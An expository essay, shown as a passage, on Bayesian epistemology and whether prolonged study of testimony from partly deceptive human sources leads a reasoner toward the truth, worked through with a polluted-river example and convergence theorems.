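# Whether long study of a question should bring a reasoner close to the truth when some sources deceive

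## The question, and the terms it needs

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how those degrees should change with new evidence. On most disputed questions, the evidence is largely testimony, written by people who saw or measured something, or claim to have. Some of these people lie, and others tell the truth selectively. We can use probability theory to learn a good deal about whether long study under these conditions should bring a reasoner close to the truth.

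Suppose the fish in a river died one summer, and people have argued ever since about whether waste from a factory upstream killed them. A reader spends a year studying company reports, court filings, a local history and the memoirs of two retired chemists who contradict each other. She knows that some of these authors lied, but not which ones. At the end of the year she still puts the chance that the factory's waste killed the fish at about 50%.

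Her 50% could be the result of timidity or bad method, or it could be exactly right. It would be odd if so much of a year's reading cancelled out so neatly. *Suspiciously balanced evidence*, an online essay, raises this worry about middling probabilities in general, and the next section discusses it. A reply posted beneath the essay makes the fair point that a middling probability can also come from having hardly any evidence, rather than from evidence that balances. A shelf of books might contain very little evidence if the reader can't tell whom to believe. To find out which explanation fits her 50%, one has to measure how much evidence a book gives her.

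### Belief in numbers

A probability, in what follows, is a degree of belief. The usual way to give the phrase a meaning is through betting. On de Finetti's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reader at 50% would trade a $100 ticket on the factory's guilt for $50, in either direction. (People may refuse to bet, or have reasons to hide what they think, so some writers use the price she regards as fair, whether or not she would ever put money down.)

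The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is that a person whose beliefs break those laws will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, so she loses $5 either way. Some philosophers find this too practical a reason for a rule about belief. They argue instead that for any set of beliefs that breaks the laws, some other set would have been more accurate whatever happened.

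Under the other core rule, a reasoner who receives new evidence drops every possibility it excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. The proportional scaling matters once deception comes in. Evidence that would have turned up in either of two possibilities can't distinguish them, so someone who began twice as confident in one as in the other should stay that way. Neither rule fixes the reasoner's starting degree of belief, called her *prior*, and Bayesians disagree about how much reason constrains it.

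For two rival answers the arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives, the rule for updating is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true, given the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

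A source's *reliability* is the probability that its report on a question of this kind is correct. Suppose a source has a reliability of 70% and is equally likely to err whether or not the factory killed the fish. It will then accuse the factory with probability 0.7 if the factory killed the fish and 0.3 if it did not. An accusation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and moves a reader from even odds to odds of 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. A second accusation from another such source multiplies the odds by 7/3 again.

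Repeated multiplication is tedious, so people often take logarithms, which let them add evidence instead. The base-2 logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*, measured in *bits*. Even odds are 0 bits, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. An accusation from the 70% source contributes log₂(7/3), or about 1.2 bits, and a denial contributes about −1.2 bits.

| Reports from independent 70% sources | Log-odds | Odds for the claim | Probability |
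|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One accusation | 1.2 bits | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Two accusations | 2.4 bits | 49 to 9 | 84% |
| Three accusations | 3.7 bits | 343 to 27 | 93% |
| Seven accusations, three denials | 4.9 bits | about 30 to 1 | 97% |

Among the unanimous cases, the gains in probability shrink from row to row, while the gains in bits stay the same size. *Bayes' rule*, part of Arbital's online guide to the subject, explains that a piece of evidence has the same strength in bits whatever the reader believed beforehand. It also gives a medical example in which strong evidence still leaves a conclusion unlikely because the prior is low. A positive result on a screening test favours infection by about 500 to 1, but only about one in 100,000 people in the screened population has the disease, so someone who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of being infected.

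Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing counted evidence this way, in units he called bans, each worth a factor of ten. The name came from Banbury, where printers produced the tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers added up their scores. Good thought a tenth of a ban, the deciban, was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. One report from a 70% source comes to nearly four decibans. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already written about the same logarithm in 1878, under the name "weight of evidence".

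The bits in the table can be added only if the reports are independent, meaning that each has its own chance of error. If the second chemist took his account from the first chemist's memoir, his agreement adds no evidence. The bigger assumption is that the 70% is known. The reader by the river has no such figure for any of her authors, and most of the difficulty with deceptive sources is in finding one.

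### How sources fail

A source can mislead by making random errors, lying, reporting true evidence selectively, or imitating an honest source. Of these, only random error is harmless in the long run without further assumptions.

Random error is the case of the chemist with a poor memory. He is right 70% of the time, and his slips have nothing to do with one another or with whom they help. Any single report from him may mislead, and three in ten will. But the slips have no common direction, so as reports pile up the true ones outnumber the false ones by a growing margin. The reader doesn't even need to know that the figure is 70%. Provided it is above one half, a large enough pile will lean toward the truth. (This does depend on the slips being separate. If every chemist in the county learned from the same mistaken textbook, they share one error, and asking more of them won't wash it out.)

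A liar's errors do have a direction. A source is *deceptive* if it chooses its reports to move the reader toward a conclusion whether or not that conclusion is true. The company's spokesman will deny everything whether the factory is guilty or innocent, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides 0 bits of evidence. If the reader knows this, she loses only the time she spends reading him. If she mistakes him for a 70% source and counts his denials as independent reports, ten of them bring her to odds of about 4,800 to 1 that the factory is innocent. She would reach the same odds if it were guilty, so reading more of his denials makes her worse off.

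Some liars give themselves away over time, but others don't. Suppose a source is either right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time, and the reader thinks these equally likely. If she knew he was usually wrong, she could reverse his reports and learn exactly as much as she would from a source who was usually right. But she doesn't know which he is. Suppose he keeps reporting on the river, and about 70% of his reports accuse the factory. A guilty factory and a mostly truthful source would produce that record, and so would an innocent factory and a mostly false one. The two explanations fit equally well however many reports he makes. To tell them apart, she needs something from outside the record, such as a *checkable claim*, one whose truth she can establish without trusting him.

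A source can mislead by selecting evidence, without saying anything false. Suppose there are ten water samples, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer about whether a factory is guilty. Three implicate the factory and seven clear it, but the town's lawyer publishes only the three. A reader who treats them as randomly chosen will put the probability of guilt at 93%, whereas all ten would have led her to about 3%. Fact-checking can't help her, because any laboratory could confirm the three results. This is *filtered evidence*, true evidence that reaches her only because somebody selected it. Its likelihood ratio depends on how probable it was that the lawyer would show her these three samples if the factory were innocent. To estimate that, she needs information about the lawyer and his other results that she can't get from the three samples.

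A source may also imitate an honest expert, answering the reader's questions just as the expert would and lying only about the river, where she can't check. Each correct answer she has seen was as probable from him as from an honest expert, so the rule of proportional scaling applies. If she began by thinking an imitator one tenth as likely as an honest expert, she should still think so after a thousand correct answers. A spotless record rules out careless and clumsy liars, but it is no evidence against an imitator who planned to keep one.

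In each of these last cases, an extra assumption could let her reach the truth. She might assume that at least some of her sources are honest, that somebody on the other side has a drawer of samples too, or that an imitator would have had to make a mistake somewhere. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but they are about the people who supply her evidence, and she can't justify them just by collecting more evidence from those people.

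### How far, whether, and how fast

The reader's 50% looked puzzling partly because it runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Before opening the first book, she could ask how far she should expect the year's reading to move her beliefs. The answer depends on how informative she thinks the books are. A large movement doesn't prove success, because the beliefs of the reader whom the spokesman fooled moved twelve bits.

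Whether her belief would reach the truth if she could keep reading forever is a separate question. A tradition in the philosophy of science, which Lin (2024) traces back to Peirce in *Convergence to the Truth*, judges methods of inference by whether they arrive at the truth across a range of possible scenarios. A method may succeed in scenarios where sources err at random and fail in those where one source is an imitator. Under a famous Bayesian theorem, as Huttegger (2022) states it in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, a rational inquirer is certain that her degrees of belief will capture the truth about a large swath of hypotheses as evidence increases. The theorem describes her own certainty and doesn't guarantee that she will reach the truth. Critics have called this certainty immodest when it extends to hypotheses that no finite body of evidence could approximate.

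She could also ask how fast her belief will approach the truth. Before using his codebreaking method, Turing calculated how much evidence it would yield on average. Good reports him remarking that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. A report from the 70% source gives 1.2 bits toward the truth seven times in ten and 1.2 bits away from it three times in ten, an average gain of about half a bit. A reader who starts at even odds therefore needs about fourteen independent reports to reach 99%. If her sources were right only 51% of the time, she would need about 5,700. Her belief reaches the truth in the limit in both cases, but she could reach 99% within a year only with the 70% sources.

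Turing's result holds on average, and for a reasoner whose likelihood ratios are right. Good adds that the spread around the average in the wartime work was disconcertingly large, so an unlucky run of evidence could point the wrong way for some time. A reasoner whose ratios are wrong, as the spokesman's victim's were, can move away from the truth even on average.

Deception may leave her with a low *rate of learning*. Each further report then still brings some fraction of a bit on average, and she will eventually get close to the truth if she keeps studying. Or deception may impose a *ceiling*, the highest confidence that unlimited evidence of the same kind can justify. In that case, a second year with the same sort of books will not lift her above it.

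## How far study should be expected to move a belief

One could argue that the reader's 50% must be a mistake. On most questions, the whole body of evidence heavily favours one answer, because one answer is true and the truth leaves evidence. Study uncovers a growing share of that evidence, and the reader can tell, at least roughly, which answer each piece supports and how strongly. So a year of study should leave her far from 50%, whichever answer is right.

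The first two premises can fail even when no source lies. Deceptive sources can make the third premise false, that she can weigh what she finds, and later sections examine this problem.

*Suspiciously balanced evidence* quantifies the worry. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits, so anyone who answers a hard question with a probability between 10% and 90% is claiming that everything she knows about it favors one answer by at most about 3 bits. The essay's examples include whether renewable sources will generate most of the world's electricity in 2040, and whether Christians in Western Europe give a larger share of their income to non-religious charities than atheists do. Its author expected sophisticated readers to give probabilities in that range for most such questions.

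Three bits is very little. Three more accusations than denials from sources that are right 70% of the time would move the belief of the reader by the river out of the range. If she read a hundred independent reports of that quality, she should expect about seventy to be right. The chance that accusations and denials would finish within two of each other is about 1 in 20,000. Even if the reports were worthless, each as likely to accuse as to deny whatever had happened, the two counts would be that close less than a quarter of the time. She would therefore usually end outside the range if she still counted each report as 1.2 bits.

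The essay raises another puzzle about whether a basket of American shares will beat inflation by more than 5% a year over a decade. Most people's answers fall between 10% and 90%, and they still do if the 5% is changed to 3% or 7%. Knowing little about future returns is enough to explain this, without any fine balance of evidence. Someone whose forecast centres on 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, should give about 66% for beating 3% and 34% for beating 7%.

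### Selected questions and scarce evidence

Most replies to the essay object that people only discuss questions whose answers are still open. When the evidence is overwhelming, as it is for the existence of chairs, people call the matter a fact and stop asking. The first premise could then be true of nearly every proposition and still be false of the disputed ones. The essay's author conceded only part of this, because some questions stay open for years while a great deal of evidence accumulates.

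The objection is strongest against evidence that is already in circulation. Something killed the fish, and it may well have left a lopsided record somewhere, in the river mud or in a shift log in the factory's basement. Had that record reached the public, the town would have stopped arguing and the reader would have picked another question. So the first premise may hold for the river while the second fails. She spends her year on the published books, and the town is still arguing partly because those books don't settle the matter. (If the town is still arguing because half of it believed a liar, a careful reader has more room to do better than the town.)

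Scarce evidence can do the same. According to one reply, a person can make only so many independent observations in a day, and there may be only a handful available on a historical question. Suppose all the books on the river draw on four independent witnesses, each 70% reliable. The chance that they split two against two, leaving her at exactly 50%, is about 26%. With a hundred such witnesses, the chance of an even split is about 1 in 77,000. Forty books may draw on only four separate witnesses, so whether her 50% is suspicious depends on how many witnesses she has.

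The essay also offers a less flattering explanation, that people have learned to treat a stated probability as a mark of clear thinking and so turn a vague feeling of "fairly sure" into a number without weighing anything. The evidence is mixed. One reply cites large collections of scored forecasts, in which people err toward the extremes more than toward 50%. *Cognitive uncertainty*, an economics study, describes the opposite pattern in surveys about share returns and inflation, where stated probabilities are squeezed toward an intermediate value. Both findings may be right, since practised forecasters and survey respondents are different people answering different questions.

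### Doubt about one's own method

A reader can also hold back because she doubts that she is weighing the evidence properly. *Suspiciously balanced evidence* proposes a way to do this on principle. She lets the evidence push her internal estimate as far as it will go, and keeps a separate estimate of how likely her whole approach is to be sound. When she needs a probability, she combines them:

overall probability = trust × internal estimate + (1 − trust) × fallback

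The fallback is the probability she would give the claim if she learned that her approach was worthless. In the essay's example, she has 90% trust in her approach and a fallback of 75%. An internal estimate of 0 gives 7.5% overall and an internal estimate of 1 gives 97.5%, so her answer must lie between the two. The upper limit corresponds to odds of 39 to 1, or 5.3 bits. She could read another hundred books and score every one as a strong accusation without passing that limit. She could raise it by testing her approach, for instance on old disputes whose answers are now known.

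According to the essay, setting the fallback at 0 would be a mistake because it would confuse flawed reasoning with a false conclusion. The factory could still be guilty even if the argument for its guilt is bad.

This kind of doubt explains less of the reader's 50% than one might expect. With a fallback of 50% and an internal estimate close to certainty, her overall answer stays at or below 90% only if her trust in her method is 80% or less, and at or below 55% only if that trust is 10% or less. Ordinary modesty lowers 99.9% to something like 95%. A reader who stays near 50% therefore has either little net evidence or almost no confidence in her ability to read it.

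### Far, but in no direction she can name

Suppose the reader starts at 50% and thinks the year's books are good ones. She expects to finish at either 95% or 5%, so she expects to move 45 points up or down. But she can't expect to move upward on average. If she thought she was twice as likely to finish at 95% as at 5%, her average final belief would be 65%, and she should already be at 65%.

Her present probability must equal the average of her possible future probabilities, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*, and it follows from the rule for updating. Multiplying the chance of seeing a piece of evidence by the probability of guilt given that evidence gives the joint probability of the evidence and guilt. Adding up these joint probabilities over all the evidence she might see gives her present probability of guilt.

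The property fixes only the average of the beliefs she might end up with. Suppose she starts at 70% and consults one more 70% source. She should expect an accusation with probability 58%, which would raise her belief to 84%, and a denial with probability 42%, which would lower it to 50%. A rise is more likely, but a fall would be larger, so the average is still 70%. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an extreme case. Someone who believes a universal law expects each new instance to confirm it and raise her confidence slightly, but this expected gain is offset by a small chance of a counterexample that would destroy the belief at once.

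In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Gregory Lewis uses this skew to defend forecasters whose estimates move slowly in one direction for months. Critics say that a rational forecaster who expected the trend would have gone straight to the final estimate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten months and is equally likely to happen at any moment. After five months without the event, the chance that it will happen in the time left is 29%, and after nine it is 7%. The forecaster should lower the estimate slightly nearly every day, and one who went straight to zero would be overconfident.

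Deadlines aren't essential. Lewis imagines someone in January 2022 who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. She should think the next piece of news a little more likely to favour him than not. Good news might take her to 63% and bad news to 54%, which average to 60% if good news is twice as likely. She will then often record a run of small rises. At 50%, where neither answer starts out more likely, she should expect rises and falls to be symmetrical.

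So a steady drift in the reader's diary doesn't show that she was too timid. Lewis recommends checking *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true, and shows that a shorter test can mislead badly. Suppose ten claims each deserve 90%, and a bolder forecaster gives each of them 99%. Nine come true, and on those nine she seems to have been ahead of everyone else. Her error on the tenth outweighs her gains on the nine. Under the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccuracy, she averages 0.196, against 0.180 for a forecaster who stayed at 90%.

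### How much movement to expect

The martingale property also implies that a Bayesian's expected movement in belief over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, as Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0 at certainty.

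The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, and write E for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by today's beliefs. The martingale property is E[q] = p. The expected squared change is then

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

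The two results are equal at every step, so their sums over all the steps are also equal, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone whose belief starts at 50% and who receives two independent signals, each 75% reliable.

| Signals | Chance | Path of belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, for | 5/16 | 50%, 75%, 90% | 0.085 | 0.16 |
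| For, against | 3/16 | 50%, 75%, 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Against, for | 3/16 | 50%, 25%, 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Against, against | 5/16 | 50%, 25%, 10% | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Total movement and the fall in uncertainty can differ on any one path, but their averages must agree. If the question will eventually be settled beyond doubt, uncertainty falls to 0, so a person who starts at 50% should expect total movement of exactly 0.25. A single jump from 50% to certainty produces that much movement, and a long series of smaller changes in both directions produces the same amount on average.

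A reader can apply this to her own year of study. If she starts at 50% and expects to finish at 95% or 5%, her uncertainty will fall from 0.25 to 0.0475, and she should expect movement of about 0.2. If she expects to finish near 50%, she should expect very little movement along the way. If ten books in turn swing her between 75% and 25%, her movement totals 2.3, more than nine times what she should expect even if the books were certain to settle the question. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true cutoff is nearer 1.3. A reader whose belief moves this much has probably been trusting each author too much.

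Very small movement in a belief on a single question proves nothing. If a politician needs to get through a long campaign without a gaffe, the probability of success may rise by a tiny fraction of a point each day and finish at certainty. Movement, measured as the sum of the squared daily changes, would then be almost zero.

To see how real people compare, Augenblick and Rabin used data from a forecasting project that collected 593,218 probability estimates from 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of the volunteers showed some excess movement. Among those who made more estimates than average, people with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half (a correlation of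 0.71). Careless reporting could produce this much excess movement, but only if people whose beliefs were near 50% typically misstated them by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin think implausible.

People could produce this kind of excess by giving each new signal too much weight or by giving too little weight to what they already knew. In simulations with 75% reliable signals, overweighting each signal by 15% raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction to 1.16. Discounting the prior by only 5% at each step raised it to 1.14. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed much less excess movement than the volunteers' beliefs, with a ratio of 1.05, or 1.01 once the researchers removed very small trades.

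These results count against the view that forecasters are too reluctant to change their beliefs. But the size of the error may depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) applies the same identity to evidence of varying strength and finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Books by writers whose honesty is unknown are mostly weak evidence, so on that finding, the reader by the river is more likely to overreact to a memoir than to ignore it.

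Passing the test doesn't show that a belief is heading toward the truth. If a step takes a probability from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2p − 1)(p − q). This is zero when p is 50%, so the test can't detect an error in a step taken from 50%. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who always moved from 50% to 75%, which no Bayesian could do, would pass. The test would also miss a deceiver who pushed a reader sharply away from 50% once on each new question.

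### What free evidence is worth

A reader who can't expect to move toward either answer might wonder why she should read at all. I. J. Good answered this in 1967 by proving that free evidence never has negative expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

Suppose the reader thinks the factory is 50% likely to be guilty, and someone offers her a $60 ticket that pays $100 if it is. She should refuse, because she would lose $10 on average. Now suppose that before deciding she can hear one free report from a source that is right 70% of the time. Half the time the report will be an accusation, which raises the ticket's value to $70, so she buys it for an expected gain of $10. The other half it will be a denial, and she keeps her money. The report is therefore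 worth $5 to her on average. If the ticket cost $75, one report from this source could not persuade her to buy, so the report would be worth nothing. She can't expect to lose by listening in either case.

The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the evidence, she picks the one act that does best on average across all the results she might have seen. With it, she picks the best act for each result separately. In symbols, let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected payoff of act j given that result. Then

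Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

because choosing the largest term for each k separately can't give less than using the same j throughout. The two sides are equal only when some single act is best whatever the result, so that the evidence could make no useful difference.

Good's proof assumes that the evidence costs nothing, that looking at it doesn't alter the facts the reasoner is betting on, and that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that she learns the result for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to people who learn from uncertain evidence.

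The theorem uses the reader's own probabilities, including her estimate of how reliable each source is, and this matters most when some sources deceive. Suppose she thinks the company's spokesman is right 70% of the time, and the $60 ticket now pays $100 if the factory is innocent. She then expects to gain $5 by listening to him. But he always says the factory is innocent, so she always buys the ticket. If the factory is innocent half the time, she loses $10 on average.

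### When she can predict the direction

People often predict which way their reading will move them. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most students at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no view on it, but he could have predicted from his choice of university which view he would come to hold. Similarly, the reader might foresee that a year of reading the accusers' memoirs would leave her more confident that the factory was guilty.

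On the standard account, a reasoner with this kind of foresight is making a mistake, and she should either change her belief now or plan to discount what she reads. Dorst argues that the standard account itself may be mistaken, because it assumes that a rational person can always tell what her evidence supports. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when she should be unsure how confident it ought to make her.

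His main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees a string of letters and blanks, which some English word completes if a fair coin landed heads and no word completes if it landed tails. When there is a word, she finds it half the time. If she finds one, she should be certain of heads. If she doesn't, then on the standard account her confidence in heads should be 1/3 in every such case. Her average confidence is then (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, the same as before she saw the string, so the martingale property holds.

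Dorst thinks she can do better. A string that has a solution may look faintly like a word even when she can't find it, and this should leave her 2/3 confident of heads. When there is no word, she should be 1/3 confident. She can't be certain which situation she is in, so she can't be sure which figure is right. Her average confidence in heads is now (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 2/3) + (1/4 × 1), or about 58%. She started at 50%, so she can expect her confidence in heads to rise. Yet this policy is at least as accurate as the standard one in every case, and more accurate when she misses a real word.

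Dorst tested the effect by showing one group solvable strings when a coin landed heads and a second group solvable strings when it landed tails. The first group's average confidence in heads ended at 57.7%, and the second group's at 36.3%. People who drew marbles from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but easy to interpret, diverged much less. The experiment supports the claim that ambiguity makes people's beliefs diverge. It doesn't settle whether they were rational to change their beliefs, and Dorst notes that it doesn't show they could have predicted the change themselves.

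A standard Bayesian will object that if Haley's confidence responds to how word-like a string looks, then the look of the string is evidence and she should update on it. Once she does, the drift disappears. Dorst replies that people can respond to a cue without being able to tell whether they received it. That seems right about people, but it is harder to say whether it describes ideal reasoning, and the dispute about the 58% depends on whether it does.

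Dorst has to loosen his assumptions further for Haley to be able to predict her drift with confidence. Suppose she does many puzzles, each with its own coin. Dorst shows that she could start at 50% on whether more than half the coins landed heads and be nearly certain that she will end up nearly certain that they did, even though she expects each step to make her more accurate about the coins. To get this result, he has to let her forget each string after she has judged it, and count an update as rational if it improves her accuracy on the questions she cares about. He proves that such a sequence is impossible under the stricter requirement that she expect each update to improve her decisions on every question. He accepts that some readers will keep the stricter requirement.

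Even on his account, Haley doesn't yet trust the opinion she will end up holding. She is at 50% now, so she must think there is close to an even chance that her later confidence will be misplaced. The reader by the river is in the same position if she can already tell that a year of reading the accusers' memoirs would leave her nearly certain of the factory's guilt. She then has good reason, before she starts, to plan on reading the company's records too.

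## When beliefs converge on the truth

If the reader by the river could read forever, she should expect her belief to settle down. A Bayesian who starts at 50% expects total movement of at most 0.25, however long she reads, so her belief can't keep making large swings forever. *Bayesian Learning without Recall* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) describes such a belief as a bounded martingale, which means it converges, though it may converge on something other than the truth. Several classical theorems give conditions under which it will reach the truth. These conditions concern what she considered possible at the start and whether her evidence lets her tell the answers apart.

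### Savage's theorem

The best-known version comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises it as the claim that a Bayesian who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the signals are informative. Statisticians of the time complained that a theory built on personal degrees of belief was too subjective for science. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Savage answered that objectivity consists in agreement about the truth, particularly when it comes from shared evidence. If two people with different priors read the same reports and both converge on the truth, they will also come to agree with each other.

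The proof uses the log-odds. Suppose the factory is either guilty or innocent, and that, whichever it is, the reports x₁, x₂, … are independent and all follow the same probabilities. After n reports,

log-odds = prior log-odds + λ(x₁) + … + λ(xₙ), where λ(x) = log₂[P(x | guilty) / P(x | innocent)]

If the factory is guilty, the law of large numbers brings the average of the λ terms closer and closer to

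D = Σ P(x | guilty) · λ(x)

with the sum running over every report she might receive. D is the rate of learning in bits per report. Turing's remark that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative applies to it, and D is zero only if every report is exactly as probable under guilt as under innocence. If the probabilities differ at all, the total grows roughly as nD, without limit, and her probability of guilt approaches 1. If the factory is innocent, the same argument takes it to 0.

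For a source that is right 70% of the time, D is 0.49 bits. A hundred reports provide 49 bits of evidence on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Ten thousand reports provide 4,890 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 112. Bad luck eventually stops mattering because the average total grows in proportion to the number of reports, n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of n.

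The prior is a fixed number that she adds once, at the beginning. If she gave guilt one chance in a million, she starts at −20 bits, and it takes about 41 reports on average to bring her to even odds. If she gave it no chance at all, she starts at minus infinity, and no number of reports can change that.

Savage's theorem covers a finite number of possible answers and guarantees convergence only in the limit, as Baltag, Rafiee Rad and Smets (2019) note in *Learning Probabilities*. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how probable each report is under each answer. The reader by the river doesn't know these probabilities for any of her authors.

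### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved a more general result in 1949. It allows infinitely many possible answers, so it could apply to the exact share of the fish that the factory's waste killed. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives a compact version. Let X be the unknown answer, with a prior ν, and let the observations Y₁, Y₂, … be independent draws from a distribution p(· | x) when X = x. If

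p(· | x) ≠ p(· | x′) whenever x ≠ x′

then, with probability 1, the reasoner's belief concentrates on the true value of X.

The probability in "with probability 1" is the reasoner's own, so her belief may fail to reach the truth for some values of X, as long as her prior gives those values a total probability of zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) warns that this exception can matter. A person who puts all her prior on one value satisfies the theorem but learns nothing if another value is correct. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) adds that the theorem gives no way to check whether a particular value is among the exceptions. Jeffrey Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, accepts the criticism but still finds the theorem useful, because in many practical models one can choose a prior that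 spreads over all the values, and the exceptions then have zero volume.

The exception disappears for a question with two answers. If the reader gives both guilt and innocence some probability, neither can belong to a set with zero probability.

Doob's theorem also assumes that later observations are as informative as earlier ones. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the conclusion fails for independent observations whose distributions vary. This could happen by the river. Suppose the reader starts with her best source, who is right 70% of the time, then consults others who are right 60%, 55% and 52.5% of the time, and so on, each with half the previous source's advantage over chance. Every source gives her some evidence, but even if she consulted infinitely many and all of them accused the factory, the total would be only 2.4 bits. Starting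 from even odds, she could never get above 84% confidence.

### Agreement about future observations

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a condition under which the predictions of two people who see the same evidence converge. Let P and Q be their probabilities over infinite sequences of observations, and let dₙ be the largest difference, after n observations, between the probabilities they give to any future event. If every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, then dₙ approaches 0 with Q-probability 1.

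QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof that tracks the ratio of Q's probability for the observations so far to P's. For the person with probabilities P, this ratio is a martingale and settles on a finite value, which is above zero under Q. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, new observations no longer favour either person's predictions, so the predictions must be nearly the same.

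The condition can hold in one direction without holding in the other. Suppose the reader allows for a spokesman who denies everything, while her neighbour is sure that every source merely makes random errors. The reader thinks possible everything that the neighbour does, so the neighbour is certain that their predictions will merge. The reader is less sure, because if the spokesman does deny everything, the neighbour will keep expecting accusations from him that never come. For both to be certain that their predictions will merge, they have to agree completely about what is impossible.

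QuantEcon also simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, one gives the next flip an 11% chance of heads and the other gives it 89%. After 600 flips, their estimates for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but dₙ, which covers every event in the infinite future, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. It shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, so it would take about 340,000 flips to reach 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover this coin, because each person gave zero probability to a chance of exactly 65%, but another theorem guarantees their agreement. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Smorodinsky studies a weaker kind of agreement that concerns only the near future.

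### The question must be identifiable

Two people can agree about every future observation and still disagree about the answer. Suppose two readers both start at 50% on the factory's guilt, and their source is either right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time. The trusting reader is 90% sure that he is usually right, and the suspicious reader is 90% sure that he is usually wrong. Over years of reporting on the river, about 70% of his reports accuse the factory.

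| Factory | Source | Expected share of accusations | Trusting reader, before and after | Suspicious reader, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Usually right | 70% | 45%, then 90% | 5%, then 10% |
| Guilty | Usually wrong | 30% | 5%, then 0% | 45%, then 0% |
| Innocent | Usually right | 30% | 45%, then 0% | 5%, then 0% |
| Innocent | Usually wrong | 70% | 5%, then 10% | 45%, then 90% |

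Both readers end up expecting 70% of his future reports to be accusations. Their predictions match from the first day, since both start with a 50% chance that his record will be mostly accusations. Yet the trusting reader finishes 90% confident that the factory is guilty, and the suspicious reader finishes 90% confident that it is innocent. The assumptions and conclusion of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem all hold here, even though the same evidence has moved the readers' beliefs about the factory's guilt 80 points apart.

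Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe a case with the same structure that takes only one observation. Two people agree that a coin is fair and has no connection with some other event, to which the first gives a 10% chance and the second 90%. Both therefore give a 50% chance to the claim that either the coin lands heads and the event happens, or neither happens. When they see the coin land heads, the first drops to 10% on this claim and the second rises to 90%.

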